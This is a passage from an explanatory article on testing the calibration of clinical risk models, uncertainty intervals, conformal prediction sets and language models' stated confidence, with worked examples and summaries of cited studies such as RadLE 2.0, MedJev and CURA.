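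With version 8, a threshold of 32 may select quite different people. The frequencies of 1.5% and 3.5% would be easier to carry over. The programme could run the new version on stored X-rays with known test results and look for the score at which about the same share of people have tuberculosis. Fehr and colleagues consider it unclear whether this check is enough or each update requires a new pilot. Using stored X-rays is much cheaper than running a pilot, but few of them have test results for people whom only the new version would flag, because the old version helped decide who had a laboratory test.

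## Does the test still hold when the operator reweighs the interval?

An operator who moves the threshold still accepts the displayed figure, but many clinicians don't. One may discount software that has been wrong before, another may act on the top of the interval to be safe, and a third may believe the software only when the interval is narrow. Some of these habits have the same effect as moving the threshold, and testers can check them with data they already have. Others produce a new figure or select a group of patients that nobody has tested.

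### A fixed weight on the stated probability

In the simplest case, the operator multiplies the log-odds of every stated probability by a constant weight w:

new log-odds = w × stated log-odds

A weight of 1.5 turns a calibrated 30% into 22% and a calibrated 80% into 89%. The patients are the same, so 30% of those now given a 22% risk still have the event. The new figures are too extreme, and their calibration slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

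Reweighing distorts the decisions less than the figures because it keeps patients in the same order. Treating everyone whose new figure is 20% or more means treating exactly the patients whose old figure was 28% or more. The operator has in effect moved the threshold to 28%, and if the original display was calibrated, the guarantee for calibrated probabilities applies at that threshold. The harm comes from the operator believing that the threshold is still 20%.

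In the invented cohort with correct risks of 5%, 15% and 40%, a weight of 1.5 changes the display to about 1%, 7% and 35%. The expected number of events falls from 150 to 97, so the O:E ratio rises from 1 to 1.54. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would treat only 200 patients instead of 500, and its net benefit would fall from 0.083 to 0.067. At a threshold of 4%, its net benefit would be lower than if it treated everyone (0.109 against 0.115).

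Testers can calculate the effect of weighting without new patients. If the original figures have a slope of b, a weight of w changes it to b/w. For the heart attack model, whose slope was 0.72, a weight of 0.72 would give a slope of 1, and a weight of 1.5 would give 0.48. A fixed weight is therefore logistic recalibration without the new intercept. It can improve the figures or make them worse, and an operator needs a calibration test result to know which.

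Halving the software's weight on the log-odds scale pulls every figure towards 50%, so a stated risk of 5% becomes 19%. An operator who discounts the software probably wants to move the figure towards the average risk instead. If 15% of all patients have the event, the operator can do this by halving the distance between the stated risk and 15% on the log-odds scale, which changes 5% to 9%.

The arithmetic no longer works when the weight varies from patient to patient. Suppose a clinician gives a weight of 0.5 to one patient's stated 30%, because the patient is very old, and a weight of 1.5 to another patient's 35%. The results are 40% and 28%, which reverses the order of the two patients' risks, so no single threshold on the original display reproduces the clinician's decisions. The clinician and the software have together produced a new estimate, and testing it requires someone to record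 the estimate, or at least the decision, before the outcome is known.

### Acting on the upper limit

Suppose two patients each have a stated risk of 8%. The first has a 95% interval from 6.5% to 9.8%, and the second has one from 2% to 26%. A cautious clinician who treats anyone whose upper limit reaches 10% will treat only the second patient.

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, explain why this rule is generally a poor one. Treating a patient whose risk is p has a net benefit of (p − t)/(1 − t) at a threshold of t. If p is uncertain, the operator has to average the net benefit over the plausible values of p. Because net benefit is linear in p, this average equals the net benefit at the average risk. The best rule is therefore to treat when the average of the plausible risks is at least t, however widely they are spread.

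The interval's width can still matter indirectly, because it can shift the average. Most models calculate a patient's risk by putting the single best estimate of each weight into an equation. The uncertainty around the result is roughly symmetrical in log-odds, but for a low risk, converting to a probability stretches the upper side more than the lower. If the two patients' 8% comes from such an equation, the average is still about 8.0% for the first patient but about 9.6% for the second. Neither should be treated if the threshold is 10%, but only the second should be if it is 9%.

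In simulations by Sadatsafavi and Riley, models developed on small to medium samples supported better decisions when they showed the average instead of the usual figure. The gain matched that from a noticeably larger development sample. The averaged figures are less extreme, which generally brings the slope closer to 1, but their total no longer exactly matches the number of events in the development data. A hospital that switches to them should check calibration again, and can use the same patients.

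The shift can also be downward. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were 5% or more. The equation put his risk at 5.1%, but most models refitted on resampled data gave a lower figure, and their average was 4.7%, which favours no biopsy.

A rule based on the upper limit also depends on the level chosen for the displayed interval. With 99% intervals instead of 95%, the first patient's upper limit would be about 10.4%, and the clinician would treat both patients. The rule also lowers the threshold for patients about whom the developers had little data. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) propose expressing uncertainty as a number of patients. By a rough calculation, the first patient's 8% is as uncertain as an estimate from about 1,050 similar people, and the second patient's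 is as uncertain as one from about 26. Riley and colleagues cite a study of people starting chemotherapy in which predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. A hospital that acted on upper limits would tend to treat Black patients at lower estimated risks than everyone else.

The ends of an interval are a better guide to action when the interval surrounds something measurable. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which deals with light-based pulse sensors, describes a clinician who gives a drug only if a physiological value exceeds a threshold. If a 95% interval lies just above the threshold and misses are equally common on both sides, the chance that the drug is unnecessary is about 2.5%. Acting on the lower end of the interval therefore means requiring 97.5% certainty. But if the interval contains the true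 value only 80% of the time, which a coverage test would reveal, the chance that the drug is unnecessary is about 10%, four times what the clinician believes.

### The dispute over intervals for individuals

Riley and colleagues recommend that prediction models state the uncertainty of each risk, even when the single figure guides the decision. They suggest calculating how much of the uncertainty lies on either side of the threshold, rather than treating by the upper limit. If 60% lies below the threshold and 40% above, the clinician might look for more information before acting. They also think the same interval can matter to one patient and not to another. If the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, a man of 85 with several other illnesses might immediately decide against a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might want further tests.

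When consulted, members of patient groups generally wanted to know the uncertainty. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival and thought an interval around that figure might have changed the treatment.

Riley and colleagues cite Kattan and Gerds among the opponents of showing intervals, who consider the extra information an unnecessary complication. They argue that a 30% risk of death already expresses uncertainty, because nobody knows which 30 of 100 similar people will die, and that an interval around the 30% adds a second layer of uncertainty that is harder to explain. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration advises caution because patients may find such uncertainty distressing and difficult to understand. Riley and colleagues accept part of this and do not want clinicians to show intervals to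 every patient by default.

The two sides disagree less about treatment than they appear to, since Riley also co-wrote the derivation in which only the average risk counts. They still disagree about what a wide interval is useful for. The case for ordering further tests because the interval is wide is weaker than it looks. Suppose 100 patients have a stated risk of 8%, and a scan would divide them into 80 with a risk of 5% and 20 with a risk of 20%. At a treatment threshold of 10%, treating those 20 means 4 correct and 16 needless treatments, a net gain equivalent to 2.2 correct treatments before subtracting the cost and harm of 100 scans. The gain is the same whether the 8% comes from 26 similar patients or 1,050. The interval's width reflects the development data, and a scan may separate the patients well or badly whether the interval is wide or narrow.

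A wide interval around a risk is a better reason to collect more development data, or to leave the model out of the decision. Barreñada and colleagues mention a possible rule of withholding any prediction whose effective sample size is below 10 patients. For a measurable quantity, however, repeating the measurement or using a more accurate device does narrow the interval.

A narrow interval doesn't settle the decision either. Barreñada and colleagues trained ovarian cancer models on 10,000 patients. When only the sample varied, an average of 1% of the models put a patient on the other side of a 10% threshold from the majority. When the other choices varied too, 11% did. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classified as needing a statin, depending on the cardiovascular model. Most of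 that number comes from whether the model allows for changes in disease rates over time, a source of uncertainty that the usual interval leaves out. Barreñada and colleagues still think a model with proven benefit across a population should have a place in decisions. Its benefit depends on the average result, which can be good even if an equally good model would have advised some patients differently.

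### Trusting only the narrow intervals

Suppose software estimates gestational age for 1,000 pregnancies and gives each a 90% interval. The intervals contain the true age in 900 cases, so the software passes. Half of the intervals are narrow and half are wide:

| Intervals | Number | Contain the true age | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | 420 | 84% |
| Wide | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

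If a sonographer relies on the software only when its interval is narrow, the intervals she relies on contain the true value 84% of the time. They miss 16% of the time, which is 60% more often than the displayed 90% confidence implies. Chance does not explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval around the 84% runs from about 81% to 87%.

The fault resembles a calibration slope below 1. The software distinguishes easy cases from hard ones but exaggerates the difference, so the narrow intervals are too narrow and the wide ones too wide. The developer can correct this by setting the margin separately for each group, using held-back pregnancies from that group. The correction restores coverage only for the groups the developer defined. If the sonographer then trusts only the narrowest tenth of intervals, or only those that agree with the date of the last period, coverage among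 those is again unknown.

Testers should therefore group the intervals by width and report coverage for each group. This takes more cases than measuring overall coverage. Dividing 1,000 intervals into five equal groups leaves 200 in each, enough to estimate a coverage of 90% to within about 4 percentage points.

Some software now determines when radiologists should give weight to its predictions. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a framework for reading screening mammograms that researchers including Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The framework sorts cases into three zones: reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions, and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment and give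 the software's prediction zero weight.

| | Unassisted | Standard AI | With the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of negative readings that are correct. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUROC did not differ significantly. The gain in sensitivity is large, but the article doesn't give the number of readers or cases, and its summary puts the sensitivity at 93%. The cases were also far from ordinary screening. The unassisted radiologists' negative predictive value was only 66.4%, which implies that a large share of the women, perhaps around half, had cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, even their unassisted value would be above 99%. Bahl calls for larger reader studies and validation in diverse screening populations.

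With a framework like this, a radiologist who follows the software in the two reliable zones needs to know how often it is wrong in each, and how many cases fall into the uncertain zone. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to test. If nearly all the difficult cancers fall into the uncertain zone, the software will look excellent in the reliable zones but give radiologists little help with the cancers they most need help with.

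### How conformal prediction sets the length of a list

The operator can also choose the confidence level of a prediction set, but *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a higher level means a longer list.

Conformal prediction builds such lists from any model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, explain the standard procedure, which looks like this for a 90% list and 99 held-back patients:

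1. For each held-back patient, take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result is the patient's score, and a high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th from the bottom. Say it is 0.86.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is below 0.86, which means every diagnosis with a probability above 14%.

If the model gives a new patient 55% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 12% for a blood clot in the lung and 8% for anything else, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

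The method requires the new patient to come from the same population as the 99 held-back patients. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 patients, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

The 90% is an average over patients and over possible sets of held-back cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) points out that, in theory, the guarantee holds even when there are few held-back cases. But a hospital has only one such set, and its coverage depends on that set. With 19 held-back patients, its long-run coverage will usually be between 74% and 99%. With 99, the range is 83% to 95%.

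A long list can be a useful warning. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer whose list contained three subtypes that differed in their status for HER2, a protein that determines which drugs are suitable. The list showed that the tumour needed more laboratory tests before treatment. Across four tasks, the lists contained the right answer in 79.7% of cases where the model's top answer was wrong. That figure depends heavily on list length, since a list of every subtype would score 100%.

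### Choosing the level after seeing the list

A clinician who finds a list too long may ask for a shorter one at a lower confidence level. According to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023), the coverage guarantee holds only if the level is chosen in advance and independently of the data.

Suppose 1,000 patients each get a 95% list of possible diagnoses. For 600 of them the list has one diagnosis, which is right in 588 cases. For the other 400 it has several, and includes the right one in 362 cases. In total, 950 of the lists contain the right diagnosis, which matches the 95% label. The clinician keeps the single-diagnosis lists and switches to 80% lists for the other 400 patients. If all 1,000 patients had 80% lists, 800 of the lists would contain the right diagnosis. But 588 of those 800 would belong to the first 600 patients, who would get the same single diagnosis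 at either level. That leaves 212 correct lists among the other 400 patients, so the lists labelled 80% are right 53% of the time. Across all 1,000 patients, the labels imply 110 misses (5% of 600 plus 20% of 400), but there are 200.

*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* proposes one remedy, a margin of error that holds for every confidence level at once. With 1,000 held-back cases, a standard formula for such a margin gives about 4 percentage points. An organisation can then compare several levels on its own held-back data and pick one for all its patients, knowing that coverage will be close to the displayed level. The margin does not help a clinician who picks a different level for each patient.

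The second remedy replaces the ranking of scores with e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 for true diagnoses. A high value is therefore evidence against a diagnosis. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the following rule, in which α is the permitted share of misses, such as 0.10 for a 90% list:

keep a diagnosis if its e-value is below 1/α

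One simple e-value is a diagnosis's score divided by the average score of all the cases, including the new one. Suppose the score is the odds against the diagnosis, and the true diagnoses of the 99 held-back patients had an average score of 1.2. For the patient with suspected pneumonia, this gives:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Ordinary 90% list | E-value | Leaves the e-value list at a level of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
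| Pneumonia | 55% | included | 0.7 | never |
| Heart failure | 25% | included | 2.5 | 59% or less |
| Clot in the lung | 12% | excluded | 5.8 | 82% or less |
| Anything else | 8% | excluded | 8.8 | 88% or less |

The clinician may look at this table first and choose the level afterwards. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) reverses the procedure, so the user fixes the length of the list and the level follows from it. A clinician who wants no more than two diagnoses here has to accept a level of 82%.

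Whenever a list misses the true diagnosis, that diagnosis has an e-value of at least 1/α, whatever the reason for choosing α. Count 1/α for each miss and 0 for each hit. The average of these counts cannot exceed the average e-value of the true diagnoses, which is at most 1. If α is always 0.10, at most 10% of the lists can miss, which is the ordinary guarantee. The clinician who switched from 95% to 80% had 12 misses that count 20 each and 188 that count 5 each. The average over all lists is 1.18, so valid e-values could not have produced them.

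Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proved that every method with this kind of protection is equivalent to an e-value method. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that there may be other ways to define protection against a significance level chosen after seeing the data.

The protection makes the lists less informative. At 90%, the e-value list in the example includes all four diagnoses, so it rules nothing out, while the ordinary list has two. The guarantee is also weaker than the labels suggest. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the guarantee allows some distortion as long as it is under control on average. If the clinician's 600 lists at 95% had 12 misses and the 400 lists at 80% had 140, the ratio of the actual to the allowed miss rate would average 0.94 across all the lists, within the limit of 1.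 Yet the lists labelled 80% would contain the right diagnosis only 65% of the time. A hospital that lets clinicians choose the level should therefore count the misses under each label, whichever method produced the lists.

### People who use prediction sets

A list of possible diagnoses can have the right coverage and still not help the person reading it make a decision. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the link between coverage and a decision maker's goals is unclear. A clinician who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" cannot tell whether the probability of heart failure is 45% or 15%, so cannot compare it with a decision threshold. The clinician also has to decide about one patient using a guarantee that concerns an average over many.

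Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid lay participants. Participants had to recognise objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, name the emotion in online comments, or classify names in sentences. One third worked without help, one third saw the model's three most likely answers, and one third saw a conformal list of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list for coverage and told participants what that coverage was.

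Participants given conformal lists were more accurate in all three tasks than those given three answers, by a medium effect (0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations). They chose an answer from the list about as often as the list's stated coverage, for example 95% of the time when coverage was 94%. Those given three answers relied on them slightly more than they should have. The trial supports varying the length of the list with the difficulty of the case, and suggests that lay people can give such lists roughly the right weight.

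But the study also found that in the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with a cruder method that gave slightly longer lists (2.77 answers on average instead of 2.49), accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. That comparison was not preregistered, but it suggests that a list's usefulness depends on more than its coverage. Cresswell and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may not hold for the cases with long lists, where people most need to know how far to trust them.

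*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes a larger experiment, in which 599 lay participants each labelled 16 images. Accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with prediction sets. The sets' small overall advantage came from hard images that the researchers had distorted, so they no longer resembled the training data. On some of these, the sets averaged 30 labels, and accuracy was 45% with the sets, 17% with the top answer and 24% without help. On others, the sets averaged 91 labels, and people did no better with them (51%) than alone (52%). On easy distorted images, the top answer worked better than a set.

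Long lists evidently take effort to use. When participants with prediction sets mislabeled an undistorted image, the correct label was on their list 60% of the time.

An organisation can go further and prevent users from choosing anything outside the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a human-subject study in which people were more accurate under this rule than when they were free to leave the list. But with 90% coverage, the rule guarantees an error in one case in ten, including cases that the user would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a method that keeps the frequency of this harm, in which the rule forces an error the user would have avoided, below a limit the designer chooses (*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*). In data from two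 studies, they found that less harm came with lower accuracy.

Medical evidence is at an earlier stage. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) lists a study of software that gives pathologists a set of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set, for skin samples. In 56 cases where five pathologists had split three to two, the sets included 64.3% of the minority diagnoses, so they partly reflected disagreement between experts. According to the abstract, researchers still need real-world deployments to learn how such sets affect pathologists' work.

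### Which settings need a new test

An organisation with three possible thresholds, two interval levels and four hospitals needs separate test data only for each hospital, because patients, measurements and treatments may differ between hospitals. One set of patients, with stated probabilities and outcomes, is enough to calculate the net benefit at all three thresholds. The interval level changes the limits around a stated risk but not the risk itself, and testers can count the coverage of 80% and 95% intervals for gestational age on the same pregnancies. At 200 events per hospital, the test needs 800 events, compared with 4,800 if all 24 combinations were tested separately, though 200 per hospital is too few if the event is rare.

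Reweighting adds more settings, and they differ greatly in cost:

| What the operator does | New data? | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Applies one fixed weight to every probability | No | Divide the slope by the weight and redraw the calibration curve |
| Treats by the upper limit | No, if they stored the intervals | Count correct and needless treatments under the rule |
| Trusts only narrow intervals | Often more cases | Measure coverage separately in each group |
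| Chooses the level by a written rule | No | Apply the rule to stored cases and count misses under each label |
| Chooses the level or weight by judgement | Yes | Record each choice before the outcome is known |
| Updates the software | New predictions, and sometimes new outcomes | Run the new version on stored cases, then fill gaps in the outcomes |

If each of the four hospitals wants separate calibration curves for patients with narrow intervals and patients with wide ones, for instance, the total rises from 800 events to 1,600. Stored data must also come from a period when the software did not influence treatment, or the outcomes will partly reflect the old rule.

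Testing takes the most work when clinicians choose the level by judgement, because testers cannot reconstruct those choices afterwards. Two clinicians may choose different levels for the same patient, and the same clinician may choose differently on a busy night. A hospital that lacks the resources to record these choices can fix the level in the software's settings or write down when clinicians may change it. Testers can then apply that rule to old cases and periodically check that clinicians follow it.

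## Can the confidence a language model states be tested the same way?

Testers can use the same basic test on a language model. They collect cases with known diagnoses, record the model's answer and confidence for each, and count how often the answers at each confidence level are right. But the result depends on how they obtain the confidence, what they count as a correct answer, and the model's instructions, which an operator can change in minutes.

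### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it answers a case with "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung, using three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 80%. Their product, 43%, is the probability that the model writes exactly this phrase. Longer answers get lower products, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which is 76% here. Neither figure is the probability that the diagnosis is right, since "lung clot" would be just as correct.

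The tester can also put the same question to the model several times and count how often the diagnosis is the same, or simply ask the model to write down a confidence. The three methods can give quite different figures for one answer, as in this invented case:

| Source | What the tester does | Confidence in "pulmonary embolism" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens | 76% |
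| Agreement | Asks ten times and finds the same diagnosis in six answers | 60% |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model to write a probability | 95% |

The tester scores any of them by marking the answer 1 if it matches the reference diagnosis and 0 if it does not, then applying the usual measures. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency* (2026), which tests open models on the Spanish entrance examination for specialist training, uses the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and the AUROC. The AUROC here is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

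Confidence expressed in words can be tested too, if someone first establishes what the words mean. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) used a survey of radiologists to establish the meanings of phrases such as "may" and "likely", then compared radiologists' X-ray reports with matching CT scans. Calibration varied between radiologists and between diseases, so human reports are not a perfectly calibrated standard either.

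No source of confidence is always the best. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. Stated confidence had a smaller error than repeated sampling for Qwen3-VL-2B (0.257 against 0.281), but sampling had the smaller error for InternVL3-8B (0.194 against 0.233). Logistic recalibration cut the error of Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence to 0.150 but slightly raised the error of InternVL3-8B's sampled confidence.

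### Correct answers instead of patient outcomes

A risk model estimates the probability of one specified event, such as death within 30 days. A language model's confidence usually refers to whether its answer is correct, and that answer can be a different diagnosis for each patient.

This limits what a clinician can do with the number. Suppose a model answers "muscle strain, 90%" for 100 patients with chest pain, and 90 of them have a muscle strain. The confidence is calibrated, but the other ten may all have indigestion, or five of them may be having a heart attack. A clinician who would test for a heart attack at a risk of 2% cannot tell from the 90% whether a patient meets that threshold. The developer could instead have the model state the probability of a heart attack for every patient, which would make it a risk model that testers can check in the ordinary way.

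Free text also has no fixed set of alternatives, so someone has to decide which answers count as correct, such as whether "acute coronary syndrome" is right when the reference diagnosis is "heart attack". Kim and Kang graded the same answers by two rules. One accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, and the other required an exact match. The stricter rule lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence was too high in all 15 even under the looser rule, and the stricter rule made the overconfidence look worse although the models had not changed.

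A correct answer may also rest on a false reason. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency* compares the models' reasons for rejecting the other options with a physician's commentary, and checks whether confidence is lower when an answer is right but a reason is wrong. A calibration test that scores only the final answer counts such an answer as fully correct.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked small open models to state their confidence on several sets of questions. The hardest set was MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning in which most questions have ten options.

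| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. On easier questions the two kinds of confidence had similar errors, and stated confidence was sometimes better. A good result on easy cases is therefore little evidence of a good result on difficult ones, where a clinician is more likely to want help.

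This is partly because small models hardly vary the confidence they state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage. These models are far weaker than the leading commercial systems, which may not make the same errors.

### RadLE 2.0

A benchmark from Ashoka University in India tests the leading systems on radiology images. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version, RadLE 2.0, which has 200 cases. Sixteen models each gave a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". On the main measure, a panel of radiologists earned 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, earned 758.

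A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Since the maximum is 2,000 points for 200 cases, a fully confident correct answer must be worth 10. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering with full confidence gives on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive only if p is above 50%. A system that is right less than half the time on some kinds of case would score higher by declining to answer them. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much higher this way, especially open and specialised medical models, which tried to answer nearly every case.

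The score measures accuracy as well as confidence, so two models with the same score can be very different to work with. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence would score 758 points if it got 69% of them right. Another could get the same score by answering only 100 cases, if it got 88% of those right.

The two models' scores would also stop being equal if the designers changed the penalty. If a confident wrong answer lost 30 points, the first model would score about −480 and the second about +520. A penalty equal to the reward implies a threshold of 50%, while a penalty three times the reward implies 75%. A hospital that considers a confident misdiagnosis much worse than a referral to a radiologist should therefore recalculate the scores with its own penalty.

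The rule may not reward fine distinctions in confidence either. If a correct answer at an intermediate level also gains as much as a wrong one loses, the best strategy is always to choose the highest level or "I don't know". A model with calibrated figures of 60%, 75% and 90% would then score no higher by reporting them as different levels.

Different models came first in other rankings from the same cases. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over to a human. Accuracy has risen quickly since September 2025, when the best model was right on about 30% of cases in the first version of the benchmark. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified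 radiologists.

### Before the final diagnosis

Doctors most need to know how uncertain a diagnosis is at the start, when several are still possible. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. Each case went from a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. Given all the information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, where the study was done. But they often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions.

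The second figure sounds worse than it is because an answer failed unless it included every correct condition and no incorrect one. If a question had ten options and a model classified each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right about 20% of the time. With partial credit, the models' accuracy across all types of question was 81% to 90%. Rao and colleagues also switched off the optional reasoning settings, and newer models have appeared since they finished testing in December 2025.

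The study did not record stated confidence, so it cannot show whether the models would have given lower figures for the harder step. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, but they inferred this from which answers were wrong. The results show why each step needs its own calibration test, since a model that wrote 90% beside every answer could be well calibrated for final diagnoses and 70 percentage points too confident about its differentials.

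An exact match is also a strange target for a list of possible diagnoses. A doctor can work with a list that has one unnecessary entry, but not with one that omits the patient's disease. Testers could measure how long the list is and how often it contains the final diagnosis, as they do for prediction sets.

### Scoring a fixed list of answers

Testing is easier if the software chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, adapted a language model that can read images so that it scores each candidate answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Nobody has to interpret a sentence to work out how confident the model is, and the clinician can see how close the second most probable answer was to the first.

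MedJev answered 62.33% of 36,286 test questions correctly, with an ECE of 6.18%. Among the 14.4% of answers in which it was most confident, 92.67% were correct. A hospital could in principle accept those answers and refer the rest to a clinician, but the clinician would then have to answer about 31,000 questions. The model was right on only 57% of these.

About 92% of the questions behind the 6.18% came from one collection, which asks about figures in biomedical papers, so the result mostly doesn't measure performance in patient care. The 1,512 skin images hardly affect the total. On these images, MedJev recognised 146 of 171 melanomas but also labelled about a quarter of 909 harmless moles as melanoma. At most about 39% of the lesions it labelled as melanoma were melanomas. One likely reason is that its training gave rare and common skin diagnoses equal total weight, which tends to make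 the probabilities of rare diseases too high.

A model that returns a probability directly can also be miscalibrated. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing an answer, on 19,513 sentences, of which 44.7% contained an error. Jev placed 12,377 sentences in its lowest range, with an average error probability of 0.37%. At that rate, about 46 of them would contain errors, but about 2,070 did. The miscalibration was still easy to detect because the question was fixed and each sentence either contained an error or did not.

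### Training a model to give better probabilities

Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment (CURA) is a method for training language models to predict patient outcomes from clinical notes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, applied it to notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. These models produce a risk and do not chat or write a confidence, so they have the same target as an ordinary risk model.

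CURA first trains the language model to represent each note as a series of numbers, so that similar patients lie close together. It then trains a set of small classifiers on these numbers with three goals:

- predict the outcome correctly
- be uncertain about patients for whom the prediction is likely to be wrong
- keep each risk close to the event rate among the most similar patients, especially where outcomes in that group are mixed

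The third goal resembles a calibration test built into training. If 3 of a patient's 20 nearest neighbours died, the method moves that patient's predicted risk towards 15%.

CURA lowered BioGPT's Brier score from 0.064 to 0.038 for death within 30 days, while the AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.890. Since the ranking barely changed, most of the improvement must have been in calibration. For death within seven days, the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015.

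A model's probabilities can improve and still be poor. When the model predicted whether an intensive care stay would last longer than a day, CURA lowered the Brier score from 0.105 to 0.085. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.035. A random ranking would give an area about equal to the event's frequency, so the event probably occurred in no more than about 3.5% of cases. Predicting 3.5% for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.034, much better than CURA's. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on one database, so the results do not show whether the gains would hold at another hospital.

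Training can improve stated confidence as well. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes ConRad, a method that rewards a model for giving suitable confidence figures from 0 to 10 in radiology reports. Factual precision was 0.471 among sentences with a confidence of at least 6 and 0.642 among those with a confidence of 10, although there were only 53 of the latter. After training, the figures were useful for choosing which sentences to check, but a reader who took a 10 to mean certainty would still have been badly misled.

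### Changing the prompt

Operators control a language model largely through its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Kim and Kang measured how much this text can affect token probabilities. They took the answers that five open models gave to four sets of general questions and calculated the probability of the same words after different prompts. One prompt contained only the question. Another, which had produced the answers, also asked for the model's best guess and the probability that that guess was correct.

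| | Question only | Prompt that also asks for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average token confidence | 15% | 73% |
| Average ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Average AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when the prompt contained only the question, and too high in all 20 with the longer prompt. The average ECE was almost the same for both prompts because it ignores the direction of the error, so a tester who compared only that figure would have missed the reversal.

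A correction fitted under one prompt cannot be reused under the other. If 45% of the answers are right, a log-odds correction that raises a confidence of 15% to 45% would also raise 73%, which is already too high, to about 93%. Kim and Kang confirmed that corrections did not carry over between prompts. Changing the prompt also changed which answers had the highest confidence, and no order-preserving correction can undo that.

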